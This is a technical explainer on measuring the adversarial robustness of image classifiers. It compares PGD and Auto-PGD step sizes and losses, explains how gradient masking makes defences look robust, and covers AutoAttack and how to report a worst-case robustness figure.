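Doldo and colleagues' results are unusual because simple PGD comes close to the leaderboard while Auto-PGD doesn't. There can be a large gap between Auto-PGD and the leaderboard, as on the feature-scattering model, where Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 62% robust accuracy and AutoAttack left 37%. But PGD with steps of ε/4 was even weaker there and left 67%. Across Croce and Hein's 43 models, Auto-PGD did at least as well as plain PGD with steps of ε/4 on 40, and it was behind by more than 0.03 points on only one, an MNIST model.

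The leaderboard check can't show whether Auto-PGD really fails on those three models or something went wrong in the runs. Someone would have to rerun the attack to find out. On the three models without a large gap, Auto-PGD beat the fixed step by 1.2 points on one and 0.5 on another, and trailed it by 0.2 on the third, so these results don't favour fixed steps.

Auto-PGD has a small but consistent lead in other comparisons. Antoniou and colleagues tested it on 15 CIFAR-10 models, with one run of 100 iterations. On every model, it lowered robust accuracy further than PGD with steps of ε/4, by 0.05 to 0.52 points (0.23 on average). Their PGD started from the original image and Auto-PGD from a random point, but they expected this to matter little. Auto-PGD also beat PGD by less than one point in Liu and colleagues' tests of SDM. On ordinary adversarially trained models, the choice between a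 reasonable fixed step and Auto-PGD rarely changes robust accuracy by as much as a point.

### Schedules set in advance

An attack can also shorten its steps on a fixed timetable, without checking the loss. One such attack, GAMA-PGD, cuts the step size to a tenth at two points in the run. Another, the MD attack, lowers it smoothly from 2ε to zero along a cosine curve. For a run of T steps, a cosine schedule is

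$$\alpha_t=\varepsilon\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The step size starts at 2ε and falls to about 1.7ε after a quarter of the run, ε at the halfway point and about 0.3ε after three quarters. It is therefore larger than ε for the first half of the iterations, regardless of how the loss changes.

The Probability Margin Attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) uses two cosine step-size schedules, one after the other. The step size shrinks from 2ε almost to zero, returns to 2ε and shrinks again. The return to long steps lets the attack leave the local maximum it has just reached, while it keeps the image with the highest loss so far. The search continues from its current point instead of restarting from a random one.

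Antoniou and colleagues ran the same attack on 15 CIFAR-10 models with fixed steps of ε/4, with GAMA-PGD's schedule and with the MD attack's cosine schedule, changing nothing else. Compared with fixed steps, both schedules lowered robust accuracy on all 15 models, by an average of 0.13 points for GAMA-PGD's and 0.15 for the cosine. The largest reduction on any model was 0.40 points. These gains are about the size of Auto-PGD's usual advantage, so most of that advantage may come from ending with short steps rather than from deciding when to shorten them.

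Other work changes the direction of the step. Auto Conjugate Gradient, an attack by Yamamura and colleagues, combines the current gradient with information from earlier ones. In conjugate gradient methods generally, the weight on the previous direction depends on how the gradient has changed, whereas Auto-PGD uses a fixed momentum weight. Antoniou and colleagues report that Auto Conjugate Gradient outperformed Auto-PGD on a large set of robust models.

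### Changing the loss during a run

A change of loss can make a much larger difference than a change of step size. Two common alternatives to cross-entropy use the logits directly:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y,\qquad L_{\text{DLR}}=\frac{\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The margin loss is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin loss by $z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}$, so multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. For a cat picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/3. If the logits are ten times as large, the margin loss becomes −20 and the DLR loss stays at −2/3.

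On Croce and Hein's 43 models, Auto-PGD's average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Three models account for about three quarters of the drop from cross-entropy to the margin loss, so the average drop overstates the change for a typical model. Auto-PGD also matched or beat the best of the six fixed-step versions on 37 models with the margin loss and 35 with DLR.

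Antoniou and colleagues use several losses in the same run. Their strongest attack divides 100 iterations into three roughly equal stages, which maximise cross-entropy, then the margin loss, then DLR. Each stage starts where the previous one stopped. The step size stays at ε/4, and the attack uses no momentum. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was on average 1.1 points lower under this attack than under the best single loss for each model. This gain is about seven times the gain from either step-size schedule.

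On the Carmon model, a fixed-step attack using a sequence of losses left 59.97% robust accuracy, compared with 61.74% for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 60.67% for Auto-PGD with DLR. A fixed step size can therefore beat Auto-PGD when combined with a better sequence of losses. The gains were larger on ImageNet, where switching once from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 2.1 points on four models.

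Part of the gain comes from trying more than one loss, because attacks with different losses succeed on different images. To separate this from the effect of switching, Antoniou and colleagues ran 50 iterations with cross-entropy and, separately, 50 with the margin loss, and counted the attack as successful if either run succeeded. This gave about three quarters of the gain from switching halfway through a single 100-iteration run. The run that switched losses was still stronger on all 15 models, by an average of 0.28 points.

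Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to the margin loss worked better than the reverse order on every model. This may be because cross-entropy depends on all the wrong classes, so it can guide the attack to a promising region before the margin loss directs it toward the highest-scoring wrong class. Switching between the margin loss and DLR hardly helped, which makes sense because the two losses are so similar.

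The three-loss attack's lead over other strong attacks was much smaller. With matching step-size schedules and no restarts, it was stronger than GAMA-PGD on 11 of the 15 models and stronger than the MD attack on 13, usually by less than 0.3 points. GAMA-PGD and the MD attack also change their loss during the run, so this comparison doesn't test whether switching losses works better than using a single loss.

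### An independent benchmark

Cinà and colleagues' AttackBench measures how small a perturbation each attack needs. An attack scores 100% if, on every image, its perturbation is as small as the smallest found by any attack in the benchmark. Each attack may use up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. PGD and Auto-PGD need a perturbation budget set in advance, so the benchmark tries ten budgets for each image, with about 100 steps at each.

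On five CIFAR-10 models, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% for l∞ perturbations, and a version that targets several wrong classes in turn scored 97.6%. The best fixed-step attack, Foolbox's basic iterative method, scored 94.6%. Most of that difference comes from one model, whose defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. On that model, Auto-PGD scored 93.2% and the fixed-step attack 83.5%. On the other four, Auto-PGD led by 0.4 to 2.7 points. The benchmark used default settings throughout, so some fixed-step attacks might have done better with a tuned step size.

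No attack that ranked first in any category used a fixed step size, which Cinà and colleagues take as support for shrinking the step during a run. The ImageNet results are less clear. Targeted Auto-PGD came first with 99.2%, but the basic iterative method scored 98.0% and untargeted Auto-PGD only 97.0%. The targeted version's lead may come as much from its choice of targets as from its step size.

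Differences between implementations were far larger. The 97.0% came from the AdvLib library's version of Auto-PGD. The original code scored 39.1% in the same ImageNet test, although it did very well on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the DLR loss, but they didn't test whether this explains the gap. ART's version scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10, twenty points below the original. By default it makes five random starts while the others make one, and the extra starts use up the allowed passes before the search can reach smaller budgets.

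TorchAttacks' version stopped after a single forward pass and computed no gradients when the benchmark attacked images in batches, but it matched the original code when the benchmark attacked one image at a time. When an attack stops this way, the measured robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy, so an evaluator could mistake the failed attack for a very strong defence.

Before using Auto-PGD on a new model, an evaluator can test the code on one with known results. On the Carmon model, with an l∞ budget of 8/255 and the cross-entropy loss, a single run of 100 iterations should leave about 61.7% robust accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set. If the result is several points higher, the evaluator should find out why before using the code on other models.

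## When a failed attack makes a model look robust

A common reason that correctly written attack code fails is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients don't lead the attack to adversarial examples that exist. The gradient may be exactly zero, it may lead only to the nearest of many small peaks in the loss, or the loss may be discontinuous or change at random. Changing the step size helps with only some of these problems, so an evaluator has to find out which one is present.

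### Gradients that round to zero

Backpropagation starts from the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=p_y-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i\quad\text{for each wrong class } i$$

These derivatives all shrink towards zero as the model becomes more confident in the true class. For the cat picture with logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, the derivatives are −0.16, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the prediction unchanged, but the probability of dog falls to about $e^{-20}$, or 2 × 10⁻⁹. Most networks run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, so the computer rounds the probability of cat to exactly 1 and the derivative for cat becomes zero. The attack can still use the gradient to raise the dog logit, but not to lower the cat logit.

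If the logits are 100 times the original ones, the probability of dog is about $e^{-200}$, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so this probability becomes zero too, and so does the whole gradient. In single precision, the derivative for the true class becomes zero when that class's logit leads by about 17, and the derivatives for the other classes become zero when it leads by 87 to 104, depending on how the hardware handles very small numbers. In half precision, the whole gradient becomes zero at a lead of about 17.

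If the gradient is zero, its sign is also zero, so the attack cannot move at any step size. Zero gradients can also arise unintentionally. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) prove in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* that a network free to produce any logits can minimise the cross-entropy loss only by making at least one of them infinite. Ordinary training therefore pushes logits upwards.

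Croce and Hein found a clear case in Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, which has a clean accuracy of 81.30%. This is the model mentioned earlier, on which the step size made no difference with cross-entropy. The table adds the margin loss to that comparison and gives robust accuracy in percent under PGD with 100 iterations, five restarts and a budget of 0.031.

| Loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
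|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.94 |
| Margin | 40.37 | 40.28 | 42.30 |
| Difference of logits ratio | 57.45 | 51.99 | 44.62 |

With cross-entropy loss, PGD broke only 2.4% of the images at any step size. With the margin loss and a step of ε/4, it gave a robust accuracy within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they presumably didn't rely on cross-entropy PGD. Anyone who ran that default attack on their model would have overestimated its robust accuracy by almost 39 points.

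A simple test for this problem is to divide the logits by a constant and attack again, as Croce and Hein did with the network in the FAB paper. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, they divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Almost every gradient entry was zero at the original scale, and rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Trying several divisors helps, because a very large one makes all the probabilities nearly equal, and the attack then pushes toward every wrong class at once.

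### Losses that avoid the problem, and where they fail

The margin loss avoids the problem because its gradient contains no probabilities. If i is the highest-scoring wrong class, the gradient is simply

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{margin}}=\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y$$

Extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle still mask this gradient. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss doesn't depend on their scale, and it always lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image.

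The targeted version of DLR, with t as the target class, can't use the usual denominator, the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. It uses this one instead:

$$L_{\text{DLR},t}=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})}$$

If the denominator were still $z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}$, an attack on the cat picture that targeted frog would have a loss of −(4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = −1. Frog is the third-ranked class, so the loss would stay at −1 for as long as the ranking didn't change, and its gradient would be zero. Averaging the third and fourth logits prevents this. (DLR therefore needs at least three classes, and its targeted version at least four.)

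Croce and Hein compared the margin and DLR losses on 43 models, taking the best attack with each. The margin loss gave a robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR, and never more than five points lower. DLR is therefore the safer choice for an ordinary classifier, but it can also fail. Pintor and colleagues tested a defence that rejects unusual inputs and tends to give all classes nearly the same score. DLR's denominator became extremely small and the loss saturated, so robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 20% with DLR but 2% with cross-entropy. On another defence that rejects suspicious inputs, the figures were 68% and 3%.

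Cross-entropy failed just as badly on defensive distillation, an early defence whose training method produces very large logits. Robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. Each of these tests used only 100 pictures, but the gaps are far too large to be chance. An evaluator who ran both losses and counted a picture as robust only if both attacks failed on it would have caught all three failures.

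### Logit pairing and the rugged loss surface

A gradient can also be non-zero and accurate but lead only to a low peak nearby. The best-documented example is a group of defences from Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Their main method attacks each training picture $x_j$ to produce a copy $\tilde x_j$, and penalises the model if the two have different logits. With m pictures in a batch, it adds this term to the training loss:

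$$\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}D\big(z(x_j),\,z(\tilde x_j)\big)$$

Here D measures how far apart two sets of logits are, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Kannan and colleagues also tried pairing random unaltered pictures, which usually belong to different classes. They meant this method, clean logit pairing, as a control and were surprised when it seemed to make models robust. They suspected it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Neither method needs an attack during training, so both require far less computation than adversarial training.

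"Adversarial Logit Pairing" introduced a defence that appeared to raise robust accuracy on ImageNet to 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for the paper's own adversarial training and 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The paper reported the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of targeted attack, but all of the attacks were short. With a budget of 16 levels, they took at most ten steps of at most two levels each. Such an attack can move a colour value by at most 20 levels, while the range allowed by the budget is 32 levels wide, so the attack could not reach a given edge of the range from three in eight random starting values.

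Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) overturned the ImageNet result by reducing a released model's accuracy to 0.6%. The attack covered only that model, which had been trained with logit pairing on clean examples, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, therefore tested all three methods on three datasets. They had to train the clean-pairing and squeezing models themselves because Kannan and colleagues had not released any.

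The table gives their results on 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 76.5 levels (0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale). Step sizes are also in levels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 40 steps of 2.55, one run | 200 steps of 50, one run | 200 steps of 50, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
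| Adversarial logit pairing | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The 40-step attack used the usual settings for MNIST. Under the strongest attack, the logit-squeezing model's accuracy was 65.6 points lower than under the 40-step attack, and the adversarially trained model's was 7.2 points lower.

The drop from 70.6% to 39.0% comes from changing the step size and the number of steps together, so these figures don't separate the two effects. Mosbach and colleagues also varied the two settings independently. They concluded that the customary settings gave a weaker attack than larger steps and more of them, and recommended searching over both settings for any new defence.

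Maximum travel probably explains little of the drop, because the 40-step attack can already move most MNIST pixels across their whole range, and the same change of settings lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by only 2.5 points. The shape of the loss is a better explanation. Mosbach and colleagues plotted it around individual pictures and found many local peaks for the clean-pairing and squeezing models. A step of 50 levels can jump over a small peak that would trap an attack with steps of 2.55, much as steps of 2ε did on the feature-scattering model.

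The effect of restarts is easier to isolate because the last two columns differ only in restarts, which lowered the logit-squeezing model's accuracy from 39.0% to 5.0%. Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the final loss of all 10,000 runs on individual pictures for the clean-pairing model, and for some pictures only a few starting points led to a high loss. If one run in 5,000 succeeds on a picture, ten runs have a 99.8% chance of missing the error, and 10,000 runs still have a 14% chance. The full attack needs two million gradients for each picture that survives, so it is practical only for small models and small test sets.

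The weak attack also ranked defences in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16 levels, ten steps left logit squeezing with 27.0% accuracy and adversarial training with 16.0%. An attack with 400 larger steps and 100 restarts reduced these to 1.7% and 6.7%. The ranking also reversed on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, where Mosbach and colleagues attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Adversarial logit pairing had 31.8% accuracy under the short attack, compared with 25.5% for adversarial training, but only 3.6% under the long one, compared with 16.3%.

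Adversarial logit pairing did better than the two methods that need little compute. On CIFAR-10, it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, 3.4 points more than training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked pictures. Mosbach and colleagues couldn't tell whether such gains were real robustness or came from a distorted loss that still kept the attack from finding some errors. On Tiny ImageNet, adding it to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

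### The later case for logit squeezing

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, argued that logit squeezing works if training also adds random noise to the pictures. They began with a linear estimate of the smallest l∞ perturbation that changes the prediction from class y to class i:

$$\varepsilon_L=\frac{z_y-z_i}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_i\|_1}$$

If the logits differ by 2 and the gradients by 100, the estimate is 0.02, or about five levels. If training halves the difference in logits but quarters the difference in gradients, the estimate doubles to 0.04. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training works by shrinking the difference in gradients more than the difference in logits, and that logit squeezing with noise also shrinks the difference in gradients. Squeezing without noise left their MNIST model with no robust accuracy.

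On CIFAR-10 with a budget of eight levels, their model kept 52.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues. They knew about the logit-pairing failures and ran several checks for masking. Nine restarts lowered their model's accuracy to 49.9%, and longer runs with the margin loss lowered it further.

| Steps | Accuracy with the margin loss |
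|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

Shafahi and colleagues call the loss of almost nine points slight, but it reverses their main comparison, and they concede that adversarial training is more robust under such long attacks. They didn't combine 1,000 steps with restarts, which would probably have lowered the figure further.

Their other two checks are weaker evidence. They plotted the loss around eight pictures along two random directions and saw a smooth surface. But moving a picture in a random direction hardly changes its loss, so the plots show little about the path an attack takes. Mosbach and colleagues had found the opposite mismatch on MNIST, where the adversarial logit pairing model's loss had a local peak at the original picture, yet the model withstood their strongest attack.

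Shafahi and colleagues also enlarged the budget until it no longer limited PGD's changes, and accuracy fell to zero. That rules out a completely broken attack, such as one with a zero gradient. It doesn't show that the attack finds the errors within eight levels, and longer runs found many that 20 steps had missed.

Kanai and colleagues tested logit squeezing with Square Attack, which randomly changes square patches of an image and keeps each change that improves the attack. The attack uses no gradients, so masking them can't stop it. A ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had 20.1% robust accuracy with logit squeezing and 0.3% without it, while adversarial training gave 54.5%. They conclude that logit squeezing does more than mask gradients, and they are probably right, because the same attack fooled the undefended model on nearly every image. But 20.1% is an upper bound from 5,000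 queries per image, and a longer search could lower it considerably.

### Jumps in the loss

Square Attack had already exposed a different kind of masking in k-winners-take-all, a defence by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 1 and the two largest outputs are 3.00 and 2.99, a tiny change to the picture can reverse their order, and the next layer then receives a completely different signal. The gradient does not capture these jumps because it describes how the loss changes only while the same outputs survive.

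Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein attacked the model in several ways.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FAB, targeted | 79.28% (same as clean accuracy) |
| PGD, step ε/10 | 36.32% |
| PGD, step ε/4 | 36.03% |
| PGD, step 2ε | 34.19% |
| Auto-PGD, five restarts | 32.38% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 queries and ten restarts | 8.0% (500 pictures) |

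The best step size improved on the worst by about two points, while a gradient-free attack improved on the best gradient attack by twelve. The last two rows are also a reason for caution about the 20.1% for logit squeezing, which came from a single Square Attack run of 5,000 queries.

Gradient attacks can work on this defence if they average the gradient over many nearby points. Suppose the loss along some direction is 0.1t + 0.2 sin(5t). The loss rises overall as t increases, but its slope, 0.1 + cos(5t), is negative at 47% of points, so a single gradient is little better than a guess at which way to step to raise the loss. Averaging the slope over normally distributed points around t, with a standard deviation of 1, gives almost exactly 0.1.

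Pintor and colleagues averaged the gradient over 2,000 points sampled with a standard deviation of 8/255, ran the attack for longer, and kept the best image it produced. On 100 images, robust accuracy fell to 9%, from 67% in a rerun of the original evaluation. The longer Square Attack gave a similar result.

Averaging gradients fails on some losses with jumps. If the loss were a staircase, the gradient would be zero on every stair, and so would the average. An attack that compares the loss at different points would still detect the rise. The success of averaging on k-winners-take-all suggests that the slopes between the jumps partly reflect the overall trend.

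JPEG compression is closer to the staircase because it rounds numbers, and rounding has a derivative of zero. Some evaluations have attacked the network without the compression, hoping the result would also fool the complete system. The usual remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real component when computing the prediction but replaces its derivative with that of a smooth stand-in. For compression, the stand-in can be the identity function, since a compressed picture looks much like the original. Pintor and colleagues applied BPDA to a JPEG defence combined with another layer that obstructs gradients. Robust accuracy was 74% under the original attack, which was transferred from the undefended network, and about 1% under PGD with BPDA.

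### Random components

Some defences transform the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient differs each time the attack computes it. Suppose one gradient entry has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over these random transformations. If the values are roughly normal, a single draw has the right sign 58% of the time. An average of 20 draws has the right sign 81% of the time, and an average of 100 draws 98%. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EoT).

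Here, short steps can also average out some of the errors in the gradient's sign. If each step has a 58% chance of going the right way, steps in the wrong direction partly cancel against later ones, and the perturbation drifts towards the correct edge. With steps of ε/10, a colour value would need about 60 steps to get there from the centre, compared with ten if every sign were right. Steps of 2ε don't produce this drift, because each one sends the value to whichever edge the latest gradient points towards. An evaluator can therefore combine short steps, long runs and averaging.

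Pintor and colleagues reran the original evaluation of a defence based on random input transformations and measured 32% robust accuracy on 100 images. Auto-PGD without averaging gradients reduced this to 12%, and a longer attack with averaging reduced it to zero. Croce and Hein ran nine tests of randomised defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all nine, by more than ten percentage points in seven. They averaged 20 gradients per step in three of the tests and didn't average in the other six, where the randomness had little influence.

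Cross-entropy gave stronger attacks than DLR in all nine tests. Croce and Hein suggest this is because it keeps reducing the model's confidence in the true class. A randomised defence may correctly classify a barely misclassified picture on the next random draw, so an attack has to go well past the point where the prediction first changes. FAB searches for the smallest change that causes an error, which makes it a poor choice for such defences.

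### Finding the cause

Carlini and colleagues published a long list of recommended checks in 2019, but Pintor and colleagues note that 13 defences published after it still turned out to be less robust than reported. They therefore proposed six indicators that a program can compute from the attack itself, and suggested an order for using them.

Two indicators come before the main attack, on about ten pictures. One checks whether the gradient is zero or can't be computed. The other measures how much the loss varies close to the picture. It draws 100 random points within an l2 distance of 0.001 and compares their losses $L_1,\dots,L_{100}$ with the loss at the picture, $L_0$:

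$$V=\min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\ 1\Big)$$

A value of 10% or more counts as a warning. Because the formula divides by $L_0$, a very confident prediction can trigger the warning even when the absolute changes in loss are tiny. Checking the raw losses as well helps identify these cases.

After the attack, the program checks whether any run found a misclassified picture along the way but returned a correctly classified one. It also tracks the best loss so far and flags a run if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. On one ensemble defence, this second check flagged every picture in a ten-step evaluation. Robust accuracy was 48% in that evaluation and 0% with 100 steps. If the evaluator attacks a simplified copy of the model, the program also flags pictures that fool the copy but not the real model.

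The last indicator comes from running the attack on about ten pictures with an unlimited budget. The allowed set then contains every possible picture, including pictures of other classes, so an attack that still finds no error has certainly failed. The test is fair only if the steps can add up to a large enough change. Ten steps of two levels, for example, can't move a colour value more than 20 levels, whatever the budget.

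The table combines these indicators with the other signs of failure described so far.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Many gradient entries are exactly zero, or accuracy stays near clean accuracy at every step size | rounding to zero, or a component with no useful derivative | use the margin loss, divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, or apply BPDA |
| The same picture gives different logits on repeated passes | a random component | average at least 20 gradients per step and repeat each prediction |
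| Tiny changes to the picture alter the loss by 10% or more | a rugged or discontinuous loss | average gradients over nearby points and run Square Attack |
| Steps of 2ε beat ε/4 by several points | a rugged loss | add restarts and try another loss |
| New restarts keep finding new errors | many low peaks | continue restarts in batches until they find almost nothing |
| The best loss is still rising in the last ten steps | too few steps, or steps that are too short | lengthen the run and check maximum travel |
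| FGSM beats PGD | too little travel, or a misleading gradient near the picture | check maximum travel, then try longer steps |
| A run passes through an error but reports none | code that returns only the last picture | keep the best picture from the whole run |
| An attack fools a simplified copy but not the full model | an attack that ignores part of the defence | include every component in the attack |
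| A gradient-free attack breaks pictures that PGD missed | gradient masking, or a weak PGD | strengthen PGD, then compare again |
| An attack with no budget leaves some pictures unbroken | a broken or trapped attack | fix the attack before using any of its results |

When a gradient-free attack beats PGD, the size of the gap matters too. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points. On the logit-squeezing MNIST model, SPSA left 54.1% accuracy, 16.5 points less than the 40-step PGD attack did. But it also beat that attack by 2.3 points on the adversarially trained model, simply because 40 short steps are a weak test on MNIST. SPSA's 54.1% was still far above the final 5.0%, so a gradient-free attack can reveal a problem and still greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

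The test with no budget can miss an inflated robustness figure, and it can also flag one that is roughly right. Shafahi and colleagues' model passed it and then lost almost nine points when the attack ran for longer. Pintor and colleagues found that six recent robust models all failed it on at least two of ten pictures under Auto-PGD, and called the models' evaluations unreliable. One of the six, the Carmon model, kept 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in Croce and Hein's tests, only two points less than under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Any large error in that figure would have to be one that all four of AutoAttack's methods missed. Failing the test is a good reason to try other attacks, but it doesn't measure how far the robustness figure is wrong.

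The indicator for unfinished runs and the doubling test both miss runs that have entered a cycle. The cycle detection from Doldo and colleagues (2025) catches them. The drift measure from Huang and colleagues (2026) can help an evaluator choose which pictures to attack for longer. A small sample chosen this way should reveal an unfinished attack sooner than a random one would.

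## From single attacks to a reported robustness figure

An evaluator who has run several attacks needs to combine them into one number. The right way is to go picture by picture and count a picture as robust only if every attack failed on it. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies picture x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. For n pictures,

$$\frac1n\sum_x\min_a c(a,x)\ \le\ \min_a\frac1n\sum_x c(a,x)$$

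The left side is the per-example worst case, and the right side is the figure from the best single attack. A hypothetical test with five images and three attacks shows how much the two can differ.

| Picture | PGD | Targeted Auto-PGD | Square Attack | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | error | error | no error | not robust |
| 2 | error | error | no error | not robust |
| 3 | no error | error | no error | not robust |
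| 4 | no error | no error | error | not robust |
| 5 | no error | no error | no error | robust |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

Square Attack is the weakest of the three attacks, but it breaks a picture that the other two do not. An evaluator who reported only the strongest attack's result would give a robust accuracy of 40%, although the three attacks together break four of the five pictures, which leaves 20%.

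Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example figure partly because it prevents a common confusion, where one defence does better against attack X, another does better against attack Y, and it is unclear which is more robust. They add that in practice the result of the best single attack is often very close to the per-example figure.

Randomized models need more care, because each extra attack gives the model another chance to err by chance alone. If a model misclassifies a picture 5% of the time regardless of the attack, 20 attacks will produce at least one error 64% of the time. Croce and Hein therefore classified each attacked picture five times and used the version that fooled the model most often.

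### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to produce this worst-case figure without any settings for the evaluator to choose. It has four parts.

| Part | How it searches | Budget per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | raises the loss for the true class | one run of 100 iterations |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | aims at nine wrong classes in turn | nine runs of 100 iterations |
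| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | nine runs of 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | tries random square patches, without gradients | one run of 5,000 queries |

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original picture. A picture that survives all four parts takes 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries, or at least 8,800 passes through the model.

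The targets matter a lot on some models. Croce and Hein compared targeted Auto-PGD with an untargeted version that had five restarts, and the targeted one was stronger on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST. On the feature-scattering model it lowered robust accuracy from 49.0% to 37.3%. (The targeted version also had almost twice as many iterations, so the targets may not deserve all the credit.)

Each attack in the ensemble compensates for failures in the others. Targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, but each of the other three was more than 58 points behind on at least one.

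But on ordinary adversarially trained models, combining the parts adds little. Targeted Auto-PGD alone left 59.54% robust accuracy on the Carmon model, and adding the other three parts lowered this by one image, to 59.53%. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, the other three parts lowered the figure by at most 0.3 points on 19 models and by 0.65 to 4.3 points on the other six. On all six, PGD's result also depended heavily on the step size. A large drop from the later parts is therefore a warning that the model's gradients are unreliable.

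### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model. The median drop was 3.9 points, but accuracy fell by more than ten points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which may explain a few of the smaller differences.

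In the one exception, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 52.84%, compared with 52.81% in the original paper. The original evaluation used a PGD variant with 200 iterations and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

The robustness figure for the public version of the CIFAR-10 model by Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% after correction. Seven models with higher published figures at the same budget ended up below it, including the feature-scattering model, which went from 60.6% to 36.6%. A researcher choosing a method from the published numbers in early 2020 could easily have picked one less robust than this 2017 baseline.

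### A model whose true figure is almost known

A lower robustness figure from attacks is closer to the true value, but it doesn't show how much error remains. The attack figure is only an upper bound, so to limit the possible error an evaluator also needs a lower bound from a verifier. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained an MNIST model for which Croce and Hein could compare the two bounds at a budget of 0.3.

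| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier (lower bound) | 93.32% |
| AutoAttack | 93.96% |
| Square Attack alone | 93.97% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, five restarts | 94.58% |
| PGD with steps of ε/10, five restarts | 95.25% |
| Original paper's attack | 96.38% |

The true robust accuracy on the test set lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so only 64 of the 10,000 pictures are in doubt. Plain PGD overestimated it by at least 1.3 points and at most 1.9. Nearly all of AutoAttack's advantage came from Square Attack. (It was the strongest or equal strongest part on all nine MNIST models, and the weakest on many CIFAR-10 models.)

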